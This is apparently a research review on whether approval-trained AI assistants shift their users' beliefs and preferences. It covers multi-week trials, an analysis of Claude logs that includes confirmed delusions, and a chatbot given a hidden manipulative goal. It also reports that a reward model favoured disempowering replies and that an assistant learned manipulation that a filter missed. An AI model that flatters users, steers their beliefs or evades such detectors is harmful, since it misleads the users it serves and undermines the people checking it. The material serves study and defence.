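Nearly all of these measurements were taken within minutes after a conversation. The median participant in the number puzzle finished the whole study in 5.4 minutes. Cheng and colleagues asked people straight after the chat how willing they were to apologise, but a person who feels vindicated at that moment may still apologise the next day.

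Conlon and Schwardmann offer a little evidence on repetition, since their participants completed ten tasks in about an hour. The ordinary chatbot's effect on choices was similar in the first five tasks and the last five. However, each task was new, and the researchers did not check later whether people were still as sure of their earlier decisions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, but they mainly studied close relationships rather than over-confidence. Researchers could add a simple follow-up to the shorter experiments by asking the same people the same questions a week later, without the chatbot, and checking whether their confidence matched their accuracy again.

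## Studies over weeks and analyses of real conversations

Suppose that people in a study rate their closeness to an assistant at 4.5 out of 7 on average in the first week and 4.7 in the fourth. They may have grown fonder of it. Or the assistant may have changed, through retraining or through what it now remembers about them, and they may prefer the new version. The average may also have risen without anyone's rating changing. If 84 people rate their closeness at 4.7 every week, and another 26 rate it at 3.9 in the first week and drop out before the fourth, the average rises from 4.5 to 4.7.

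People use the word "drift" for changes in users, in who remains in the study, and in the assistant. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers stops dropouts from moving the average, though the people who stay may still be the ones who were warming to the assistant. Separating a change in users from a change in the assistant is harder, because researchers have to keep the assistant the same or record how its replies changed.

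A real change in users may also be ordinary learning. Someone who has never told a chatbot about a personal problem can only guess whether doing so would help. If they try it, find it useful and decide to do it again, they have revised their view on new evidence. Their preferences have changed only if they would now choose differently given the same information and options. Researchers could get closer to measuring preference change by letting everyone try the assistant before the first survey, so that learning what it can do would not count as drift.

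### Coming to prefer an AI listener

A single conversation can change whom people say they would confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

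Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But based on their group sizes, 68% of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, as had 62% of those who talked to a human. After the conversations, the share choosing an AI rose by about 2 points in the first group and fell by about 17 points in the second. These figures are rough because the questions before and after the conversations were worded slightly differently, and there was no comparison group that had no conversation.

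Most of the change seems to have come from people who found a stranger easier to talk to than they had feared. On a seven-point scale, they rated their human partner 1.2 points more non-judgmental than they had expected. People who talked to an AI also rated its emotional support 1.1 points higher than they had expected. In both cases, people seem to have been learning what an unfamiliar partner was like.

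The same paper reports a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. (Fang and colleagues published other results from this trial in 2025, so the two papers are not independent evidence.) The 981 people in the analysis talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss daily prompts about personal matters, daily prompts about other matters, or topics of their own choice. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human.

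| Daily conversations | Chose an AI, day 1 | Chose an AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group used the same model for the same month, so time and familiarity with ChatGPT cannot explain the rise in the other groups. This is strong evidence that what people discuss with an assistant can change whom they say they want to confide in. Most people in every group still chose a human, and only the personal group had a significantly larger drop in that choice than the non-personal group.

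The trial does not show whether people's preferences changed or they learned that ChatGPT gave decent emotional support. About 43% of conversations in the personal group involved emotional support, compared with about 10% in the group that chose its own topics, yet the share of people choosing an AI rose almost as much in both. This fits learning better, because people could learn this in a few conversations, whereas a preference that grew with each conversation would probably have grown more in the personal group.

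Dropout makes the comparison between groups less certain. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey and only 981 met all the requirements for the analysis. Random assignment should have given the groups similar preferences at the start, but the personal group was 11 percentage points more likely than the non-personal group to choose an AI. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

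One possible reason is that people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to quit when given daily prompts to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found that the odds of choosing an AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The adjustment cannot account for people who tried confiding in the chatbot, disliked it and left before the last survey.

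The researchers also had a language model label what people and the chatbot did in more than 300,000 messages. The more often the chatbot validated someone's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose an AI at the end, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. Training on approval tends to encourage validation, so the finding could connect an assistant's reward to a change in its users. But how often people shared their problems predicted their choice almost as strongly. People who are warming to a chatbot probably tell it more, which gives it more feelings to validate. Researchers would have to randomise how much validation the chatbot offers to find out whether it causes the shift.

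### Repetition and personalisation

People can grow closer to a chatbot that remembers nothing about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind in which people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh every day. For the second, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the third, it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. About 10% of the 1,107 people who began the trial dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups, and the analysis covered 992.

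In every group, closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, and its perceived usefulness and competence rose by about 0.14, for a total of roughly 0.6 points on each measure from the first day to the last. The chatbot without memory could not have adapted to its users from one day to the next, so in that group the change probably came from the users. Some of the change may have come from spending a week thinking about relationships, which the study can't rule out because every group talked to a chatbot.

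Personalisation did not measurably increase closeness, even though people rated both personalised chatbots as more tailored to them than the plain one, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. This is evidence against the common assumption that an assistant gains influence mainly by knowing its user, at least over five days.

Personalisation did affect how people responded to advice, and at first it made them less inclined to take it. After the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower, and the questionnaire group 0.39 points lower, than people whose chatbots were not personalised. The memory chatbot had nothing to remember that day, so people's awareness of what it knew about them cannot explain its lower score. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may have put people off.

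They also write that the gap had narrowed considerably by the last session. Their estimated trends imply that about half of the gap remained in the questionnaire group and three quarters in the memory group, though the narrowing in the memory group could have been due to chance.

Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.25 per session with the memory chatbot and 0.16 with the plain one, although both groups reported similar levels of disclosure. If this result holds up, surveys alone would miss an increase in the personal information an assistant receives. In a task at the end of the trial, people who had used the memory chatbot accepted more of an AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of outcomes,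 so they need to be replicated.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they were seeking advice from other people. They report that comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell in the plain and memory groups but not in the questionnaire group. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. That is plausible, but only the difference for experts remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

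The fall is consistent with the month-long OpenAI trial and with the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which sycophantic AI made human interaction feel less satisfying. But without a group that used no chatbot, it is hard to say how much of the fall the chatbots caused.

People also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with an AI (up 0.74 points on average) and of seeking advice from one (up 0.17). Both personalised groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice than the group with the plain chatbot. This may be because personalisation reminded some people how much the system knew, but ratings of how creepy the chatbot was did not differ reliably between the groups.

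Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues that gave some people a chatbot with access to their chat history. This access made no difference to their social and emotional health, but they were more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Memory may therefore change how people think of an assistant before it has other effects.

People's experience with other chatbots can also matter. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Of these, 110 then talked once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot, and about 76% stayed to the end. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their perceptions of the two had begun to converge. People's views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the new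 chatbot.

The generic chatbot was not designed to imitate anyone's companion, so much of the resemblance probably came from its users. A study that recruits experienced users could mistake habits they formed with one assistant for the influence of another. But the chatbot also remembered earlier sessions, so it may have been changing at the same time as its users.

### A chatbot that asked fewer questions

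To find out whether it was, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed 386 transcripts from those four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 with a minimal system prompt. They compared these transcripts with 145 conversations that users of two companion services, Replika and Character.AI, had donated.

Their aim was to work out each chatbot's policy from its replies. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. First, a language model put each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a request for help. It put each reply into one of seven, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how often each kind of reply led to each kind of user message, and fitted a reward for every pairing of message and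 reply. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

where $s$ is the category of the user's message, $a$ is the kind of reply, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for that reply plus the expected value of what follows. If advice has a value one point higher than a question, the chatbot is 2.7 times as likely to give advice.

This fitted reward is a set of numbers chosen to make the chatbot's behaviour look sensible. It is not the reward that the developer used in training, so it cannot show whether the developer rewarded approval, engagement or anything else. On conversations left out of the fitting, the method predicted replies about as well overall as a table of how often each reply followed each kind of message. It did better than the table for rare messages, including some that matter for safety. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply did better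 still, which shows that the reply depends on more than the user's latest message.

The policies differed most when users described inner distress. GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its conversations involved many different characters. These comparisons don't separate differences between the chatbots from differences between their users, since Character.AI and Replika users chose which conversations to donate, while GPT-4.1 users were taking part in a study.

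Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions. When something outside had upset the user, the estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by 6.5 percentage points a week, or about 19 points from the first week to the fourth. For inner distress, it fell by 8.3 points a week, or about 25 points in total. Replies that pushed back, set boundaries or referred the user elsewhere, counted as a single category, became more common for inner distress. Across all conversations, setting boundaries accounted for 55% of this category's growth, referrals for 37% and pushback for 8%.

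Chu and colleagues then checked whether the drift occurred because users brought different problems. The mix of user messages showed no detectable change from week to week. When they held the mix constant at its first-week level, the overall share of follow-up questions still fell by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 in the original data. Li's method for comparing two assistants likewise separates a change in how well an assistant handles each kind of request from a change in what users ask for.

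The result for inner distress is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. A simpler analysis that allowed for differences between users confirmed the fall in questions about outside troubles, but the fall for inner distress could have been due to chance. The five categories also cannot capture every change in what users write. For example, a person might describe the same kind of distress in more detail by the fourth week, leaving less to ask about.

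Memory is another possible innocent explanation for the decline in questions. By the fourth session, GPT-4.1 had a record of the earlier ones, so it may have had less reason to ask about events the user had already described, such as a divorce. In that case, the same weights were responding to a longer history, and the policy need not have changed. Researchers could test this by sending the fourth week's messages to the same model with its memory cleared. If the questions returned, memory would be responsible for the decline. Researchers would then have to decide whether the missing questions would have helped.

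Chu and colleagues also found signs that the policy varied between users. In the group that scored higher for depression, anxiety and loneliness, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question about outside troubles. They treat this as exploratory because some groups were small. People in that group may also write differently, so the finding does not show that GPT-4.1 had identified them as vulnerable.

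### Severe cases in 1.5 million conversations

Studies with a hundred or a thousand participants can easily miss rare harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Automated tools labelled and summarised the conversations without showing the raw chats to the four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic.

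The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

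| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | A user hands over moral judgement to Claude | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

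A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Cases that were at least moderate made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

The exact rates depend heavily on the classifier, which was another Claude model. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the reported figure. But the initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant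 conversations, which pushes the estimate down.

The summaries of these conversations show more about how the problem arises. In cases of reality distortion, Claude mainly endorsed what the user already believed, for instance that relatives and government agencies were coordinating against them, and seldom invented things. The user built on each endorsement, and these conversations usually escalated. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send were usually steadier, as people kept returning for another.

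Some people acted on what they had read and ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of false beliefs. Most of them still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say that the words had not felt like their own. These cases are the most direct evidence that conversations with a deployed assistant have been involved in harm to users. They do not show that training on user feedback produced the replies, or that the beliefs started with Claude.

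### How users and a reward model rated these replies

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in Anthropic's feedback data that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. If a developer used thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward, training could encourage more of the same behaviour.

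The effect of training on these ratings depends on how people would have rated a different reply to the same prompt. The covariance formula for sycophancy compares replies to the same prompt, but the feedback data compare different conversations. A person discussing a breakup may give more thumbs-up ratings than a programmer whose code has just failed, however Claude replies. Part of the difference in ratings could therefore come from the topic or the person.

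A second test avoids this problem by having a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, rate replies to synthetic prompts. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for disempowerment. This is evidence that a reward used in training can favour the wrong replies even when its designers have tried to prevent that. Because the prompts were synthetic, the test cannot show how often this affects a deployed assistant.

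Sharma and colleagues suggest that these results may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but that people may also have a lasting wish to defer. These explanations call for different remedies. A reward that counts later regret would better serve someone who enjoys a moral verdict today and regrets it next month. Someone who still wants verdicts after years of receiving them would give the same rating whenever they were asked, and it would be unclear whether they already had that wish before using the assistant or developed it through use.

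The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around then, so the assistant's policy may have changed. But different people may have started leaving feedback, or the same people may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. Running the same stored prompts through each version of Claude would show how much of the rise came from the model.

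### Why logs rarely show lasting change

To protect privacy, Anthropic's study analysed each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone from one week to the next. For example, Alice might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulating her, accept its verdict and leave him. The researchers could not tell from the log what she believed before her first message, whether a friend would have told her the same thing, or how she felt about the decision a year later. They would see regret only if she returned to the same conversation to express it. The count of people who had acted against their values is therefore probably too low, as the researchers say, though the classifier's false positives could inflate it.

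Users also choose which conversations to have. Sharma and colleagues found that people nearly always asked for the moral judgements they received. Someone who already suspects a conspiracy is more likely to ask Claude to confirm it, so a strong belief may lead to Claude's endorsement as well as result from it. The escalation within conversations may have a similar explanation. Users who find a reply absurd can leave, so long conversations will contain a larger share of people who were receptive from the start.

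The study found that signs of disempowerment were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. This is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but it is weaker evidence that attachment makes people easier to mislead. The same classifier rated both the user characteristics and the signs of disempowerment from the same transcript, so a disturbing conversation may have raised its ratings on every scale.

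Researchers can draw causal conclusions from logs when a company randomly assigns people to different versions of an assistant and links each person's records over time. The month-long OpenAI trial came close to this, combining random assignment with surveys and transcripts, but it varied the topic of conversation, not the model's training. No study described here randomly assigned people to assistants that differed only in how much their training had rewarded approval and then followed those people for weeks.

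### Whether users became more predictable

None of these studies measures how accurately anyone could predict a user's next message or choice, so they provide no direct evidence for or against Russell's claim as applied to assistants.

The OpenAI trial shows that preferences can shift without becoming easier to predict. The share of all participants who chose an AI for personal issues rose from 25.4% at the start to 31.9% at the end. For someone who knew only the overall share, the entropy of a participant's answer rose from 0.82 to 0.90 bits, because the share moved towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. The polarised users that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated moved well past 50% and became more predictable. This calculation treats participants as interchangeable, and someone who knew each person's history might have found their answers easier or harder to predict.

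The four weeks of GPT-4.1 conversations provide better data for such a test. Chu and colleagues found that the mix of user messages stayed about the same, but that reveals little about how predictable the messages were. Someone who strictly alternates between distress and small talk produces the same mix as someone who picks between them at random each time, but the next message has 0 bits of uncertainty in the first case and 1 bit in the second. The researchers already estimate how likely each kind of message is to follow each kind of reply. Calculating the entropy of those probabilities separately for each week would show whether users' messages became easier to predict.

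The calculation would need equal amounts of data from each week, because entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low and would make users look more predictable in weeks with less data. It would also need a comparison group whose chatbot had no memory, since people may settle into routines with any chatbot they use every week.

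## What designers can measure and change

A company that trains an assistant on its users' reactions has to choose which reactions to reward, how much weight to give them and how far into the future to count them. It can also limit the assistant's influence directly, test for changes in users before a release and keep checking afterwards. Every option has drawbacks, and most of the evidence for limiting influence comes from simulations.

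### Choosing the signal

Thumbs-up ratings and hearts are easy to collect, but users usually give them before they know how the advice turned out. A company could also ask later. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and users rate 1% of them on the spot, which gives 10,000 ratings. If the company writes to the users behind another 1% two weeks later and one in 20 answers, it gets 500 later ratings. That is enough to check whether quick ratings agree with later ones for each kind of conversation, though it is not much to train on. The two might agree well for programming and badly for advice about relationships. The company could then stop rewarding the assistant for quick ratings where they mislead.

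Later ratings have a different weakness, because the assistant has had two weeks to change the person who gives them. Ratings from outsiders avoid this problem, but outsiders cost money, need access to private conversations, and may not know what the user wanted.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses decoupled approval, an idea from Uesato and colleagues in which a system is rewarded for an action other than the one it took. A chatbot could send the user one reply and then ask for a rating of a second reply to the same message. If the first reply puts the user in a generous mood, any boost in the rating goes to the second reply, so training does not systematically favour replies that create such moods. However, the user has to read both replies and may still rate the second highly because it is flattering.

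### Setting the weight and the horizon

The weight on approval determines how much training favours approval over the other qualities the company rewards. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one for helpfulness, and the flattering one scores 1 point higher for approval. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, the honest reply gains 0.35 points, so training favours it as long as approval has a weight below 0.35. On a prompt where the honest reply leads by only 0.2 points, training favours flattery once the weight on approval passes 0.14. Lowering the weight therefore reduces the number of prompts on which training favours flattery, but does not eliminate them. Training several versions with different weights, as Meta did with hearts, shows how quickly the side effects grow, but requires extra training runs. The agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues is more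 precise, but covers only false beliefs that software can recognise.

Shortening the horizon is a simple way to discourage slow influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated recommenders with short and long horizons. They represented each user's tastes and each item as a direction on a circle. Engagement is 1 when the two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. Users' tastes start at around 130° and tend to move towards whatever tastes the users expect their feed to satisfy.

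The researchers also made users choose more consistently near 80° and especially near 270°. With their settings, a user who picks from a full range of content has an average engagement of about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. If the content falls into 36 equally spaced directions, the entropy of the user's choice is about 4.9 bits at 80° and 3.7 bits at 270°. The recommender can therefore gain by moving users to where they are more predictable, as Russell described.

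A recommender with a long horizon drove users' tastes to one region of the circle. A recommender with a horizon of one step had the same effect more weakly, and total engagement was 5.71 instead of 7.49. With random content, users drifted the opposite way. The researchers built in the reward for predictability, so the result shows what a recommender does when that reward exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms.

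### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

A designer can also forecast how a new policy would change its users and penalize it for unwanted changes. Carroll and colleagues do this with records of what earlier policies showed people and what those people chose.

1. They assume a rule that links tastes to choices. The chance that a user picks item $x$ depends on its share of the feed $s_t$ and on how well it fits the user's tastes $u_t$, with $\beta$ setting how consistently the user chooses:

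$$P(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}$$

2. They train a neural network to infer tastes. The records contain only feeds and choices, so the network outputs a range of likely tastes for the next step, the rule converts these into a predicted choice, and training corrects the network when people chose something else.

3. They simulate the new policy. It selects a feed, the network and the rule produce a choice, and both join the user's history before the next step. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the user's tastes.

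4. They simulate the same user under a policy they consider safe. One network works backwards from the records to the user's starting tastes, and another predicts how those tastes would have developed under the safe policy.

5. They compare the two forecasts and penalise the difference.

The comparison asks how much better the chosen items suit the user whom the new policy has produced than the user whom the safe policy would have produced:

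$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Carroll and colleagues use two versions of $u_t^{\text{safe}}$. The first is the user's starting tastes. The second is the tastes the user would have developed with random content, which they call natural preference shifts. They subtract a multiple of the $D$ for each version from engagement. If each multiple is one third, the objective becomes the average of three ratings of the same items, based on the user's changed tastes, the starting tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with random content.

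Suppose one policy leaves Alice's tastes unchanged and gets 0.7 on all three ratings. Another teaches her to love burgers and gets 0.9 from the new Alice, 0.2 from the Alice who first asked for help, and 0.3 from the Alice who would have developed with random suggestions. The second policy is better on engagement alone, but the first has a higher average across the three ratings, at 0.7 compared with about 0.47.

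The simulated recommenders earned these totals, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Whose tastes rate the items | One-step horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | One-step horizon, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Users after random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
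| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the best sum of all. This suggests that a long horizon gives the system more scope to pursue whatever the objective rewards, and is not harmful in itself. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which would worry most companies, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. Compared with the one-step recommender without a penalty, the loss is only 8%.

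The improvement in the sum is partly circular, because the penalised recommenders were trained on the same ratings that make up the sum. It shows that training can satisfy the penalty. Whether users are better off depends on whether the policies labelled safe are in fact safe.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The method also worked in a more practical test, where training used only the model learned from past records. When tested on the simulated users afterwards, the penalised recommender had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. But the learned model overestimated how well the worst policy would do. It estimated that users who had been shown random content would rate the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's items at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, so it seems better suited to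 comparing candidate policies than to certifying that one is safe.

Real users would be harder to model. The method needs the right rule in the first step, and different tastes can sometimes explain the same choices. In the simulation, a moderately wrong rule had little effect on accuracy, but a worse one reduced it. The past records also came from a varied mix of policies, half of them close to random. A company that has only shown people its best guesses would have much less to learn from. Users of an assistant also write messages instead of choosing from a list, so a model of them would have to be something like the simulated users whose faults Kirk and colleagues measured.

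### Choosing a baseline

A penalty on influence depends on the baseline the designer compares the user with. If the baseline is the user's starting tastes, the designer penalizes all growth. Another baseline is natural preference shifts, ideally the changes in a person who could see all the content there is and had time to take it in. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues approximate these shifts with random content. But in their simulation, random content moves users' preferences towards 80° only because people with preferences near 80° choose more consistently, which is hardly a reason to call the change natural.

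The designer of an assistant would need a baseline other than random replies, which would make no sense for an assistant. Suppose Alice's liking for fast food starts at 5 on a ten-point scale. After three months it would be 6.5 with the new version of the assistant, 6.2 with the current version, 5.5 with no assistant and 4 with a dietitian. The new version's excess influence is then 0.3 points relative to the current version, 1.0 relative to no assistant and 2.5 relative to the dietitian. The current version is the easiest baseline to test against, but it allows drift to accumulate. Ten releases that each add 0.3 points could all pass a limit of 0.5 and still add 3 points in total.

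Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, leave the baseline open and propose a firm limit on influence instead of a penalty. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. If $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the assistant's policy and $\pi_0$ for the baseline, the divergence is

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

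where $d$ is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

$B$ caps total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps influence at each step. The advantage over a penalty is that these caps rule out larger shifts, however much engagement they would bring. But the proposal is a sketch without experiments, and its formulas do not quite do what Kanwal and Tran want.

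$\Delta_\theta$ measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far the person moved in the last step, so the cap doesn't limit the speed of change as intended. With a cap of 0.5, a sudden jump of 0.4 would be allowed, while a slow drift of 0.1 a week would break the cap in the sixth week. Limiting speed would require a cap on the change in $\Delta_\theta$ from one step to the next. The budget also counts a lasting shift again at every step, so a single shift of 0.2 that lasts 20 weeks uses 4 units.

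A more serious problem is that the formula averages before it measures the distance. If an assistant moved half its users far to the left and the other half equally far to the right, a company that applied the formula to all its users would find no influence. Measuring each person's distance first and then averaging would reveal the polarisation.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues instead stop rewarding influence, without setting a limit on it. They divide the world into parts that the system may use to earn reward and parts they call delicate, which are hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their main example of a delicate part is a user's preferences. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that an action earns other than through its effect on the delicate parts.

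To calculate it, the designer assumes the user's preferences develop as they would after some default action, then works out the reward the assistant's action would earn from that user. In the nudging example from the theory section, nudging first earned 3.4 approvals over five turns, compared with 3.0 for never nudging. If the designer holds the user's tastes at "varied" when calculating the reward, nudging first earns $0.4+4\times0.6=2.8$. This is 0.2 fewer approvals than never nudging, and the difference is the same at every horizon, so nudging no longer increases the reward used in training.

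The user's preferences still affect what the assistant does. In another of their examples, a person blocks an agent's short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. If the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short route. An assistant with this kind of objective would likewise adapt to tastes that changed for other reasons, but it would gain nothing by changing them itself.

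The designer can hold users' preferences fixed, apply a simple rule for how they usually develop, or simulate them under a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods in the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The simulated policy worked slightly better than the others.

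Some drift remained, because users in this toy world become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Removing the reward for influence is therefore enough only when the side effects of ordinary behaviour are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it is easier to disprove than to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions. A lonely person who talks to one chatbot every night has less of that protection.

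The objective is also hard to calculate for real people. Measuring it beyond a single step would require a conversation to continue as if the assistant had said one thing while the user's preferences developed as if it had said another. No experiment can do this without further assumptions, so the designer needs a simulation. The objective also would not prevent ordinary sycophancy, which earns approval without changing the user.

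A simpler, related method is to learn a model of people's preferences, freeze it and use it to supply the reward. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a way of holding preferences fixed. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps retraining its reward model on recent feedback restores the reward for influencing users, because users the assistant has changed help set the next reward.

### Whether detectors can replace asking users

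Before release, having software flag manipulation in test conversations would be more convenient than asking people what they believe. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot based on GPT‑4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

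The researchers then applied nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. The best, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the change in belief and so explained about 2% of the variation. The other eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues point out that a conversation full of manipulative language can leave beliefs unchanged, and that detectors can miss subtle steering that works.

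This is a demanding test, because people's ratings also change for no clear reason. In conversations where a personalised chatbot had no hidden goal, the average change was close to zero, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 23 points. No detector could predict such random changes, so one that does poorly on this test may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what its makers intended.

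Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.46. The models also received each person's first rating, which probably helped, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. A company would still have to survey users to get that rating. The best model, GPT‑4o, was wrong by 14 points on average. It predicted an average change of 2.0 points and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1, while the real average was 3.3. These errors are as large as the effects a release test would need to detect.

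Detectors are more useful for measuring what the assistant does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, with real stakes for some decisions. A company could run detectors on every candidate version and reserve tests with people for the few it might release. Low detector scores would not justify skipping those tests, because the filter in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues led the assistant to learn a form of manipulation that the filter missed.

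### A worked release test

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant makes people more over-confident. It randomly gives half of the participants the new version and keeps the other half on the current one as a held-out group. It does not retrain either version during the four-week study. At the start and end, everyone answers 20 factual questions without the assistant and states how sure they are of each answer.

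The company wants to detect a rise of 5 points. If over-confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times20^2}{5^2}\approx251$$

people in each group. If 30% drop out, the company has to recruit about $251/0.7\approx359$ per group, or 718 in total. At \$12 an hour, the rate Shen and colleagues paid, two hours of surveys per person would cost about \$17,000, a small sum for a company with millions of users.

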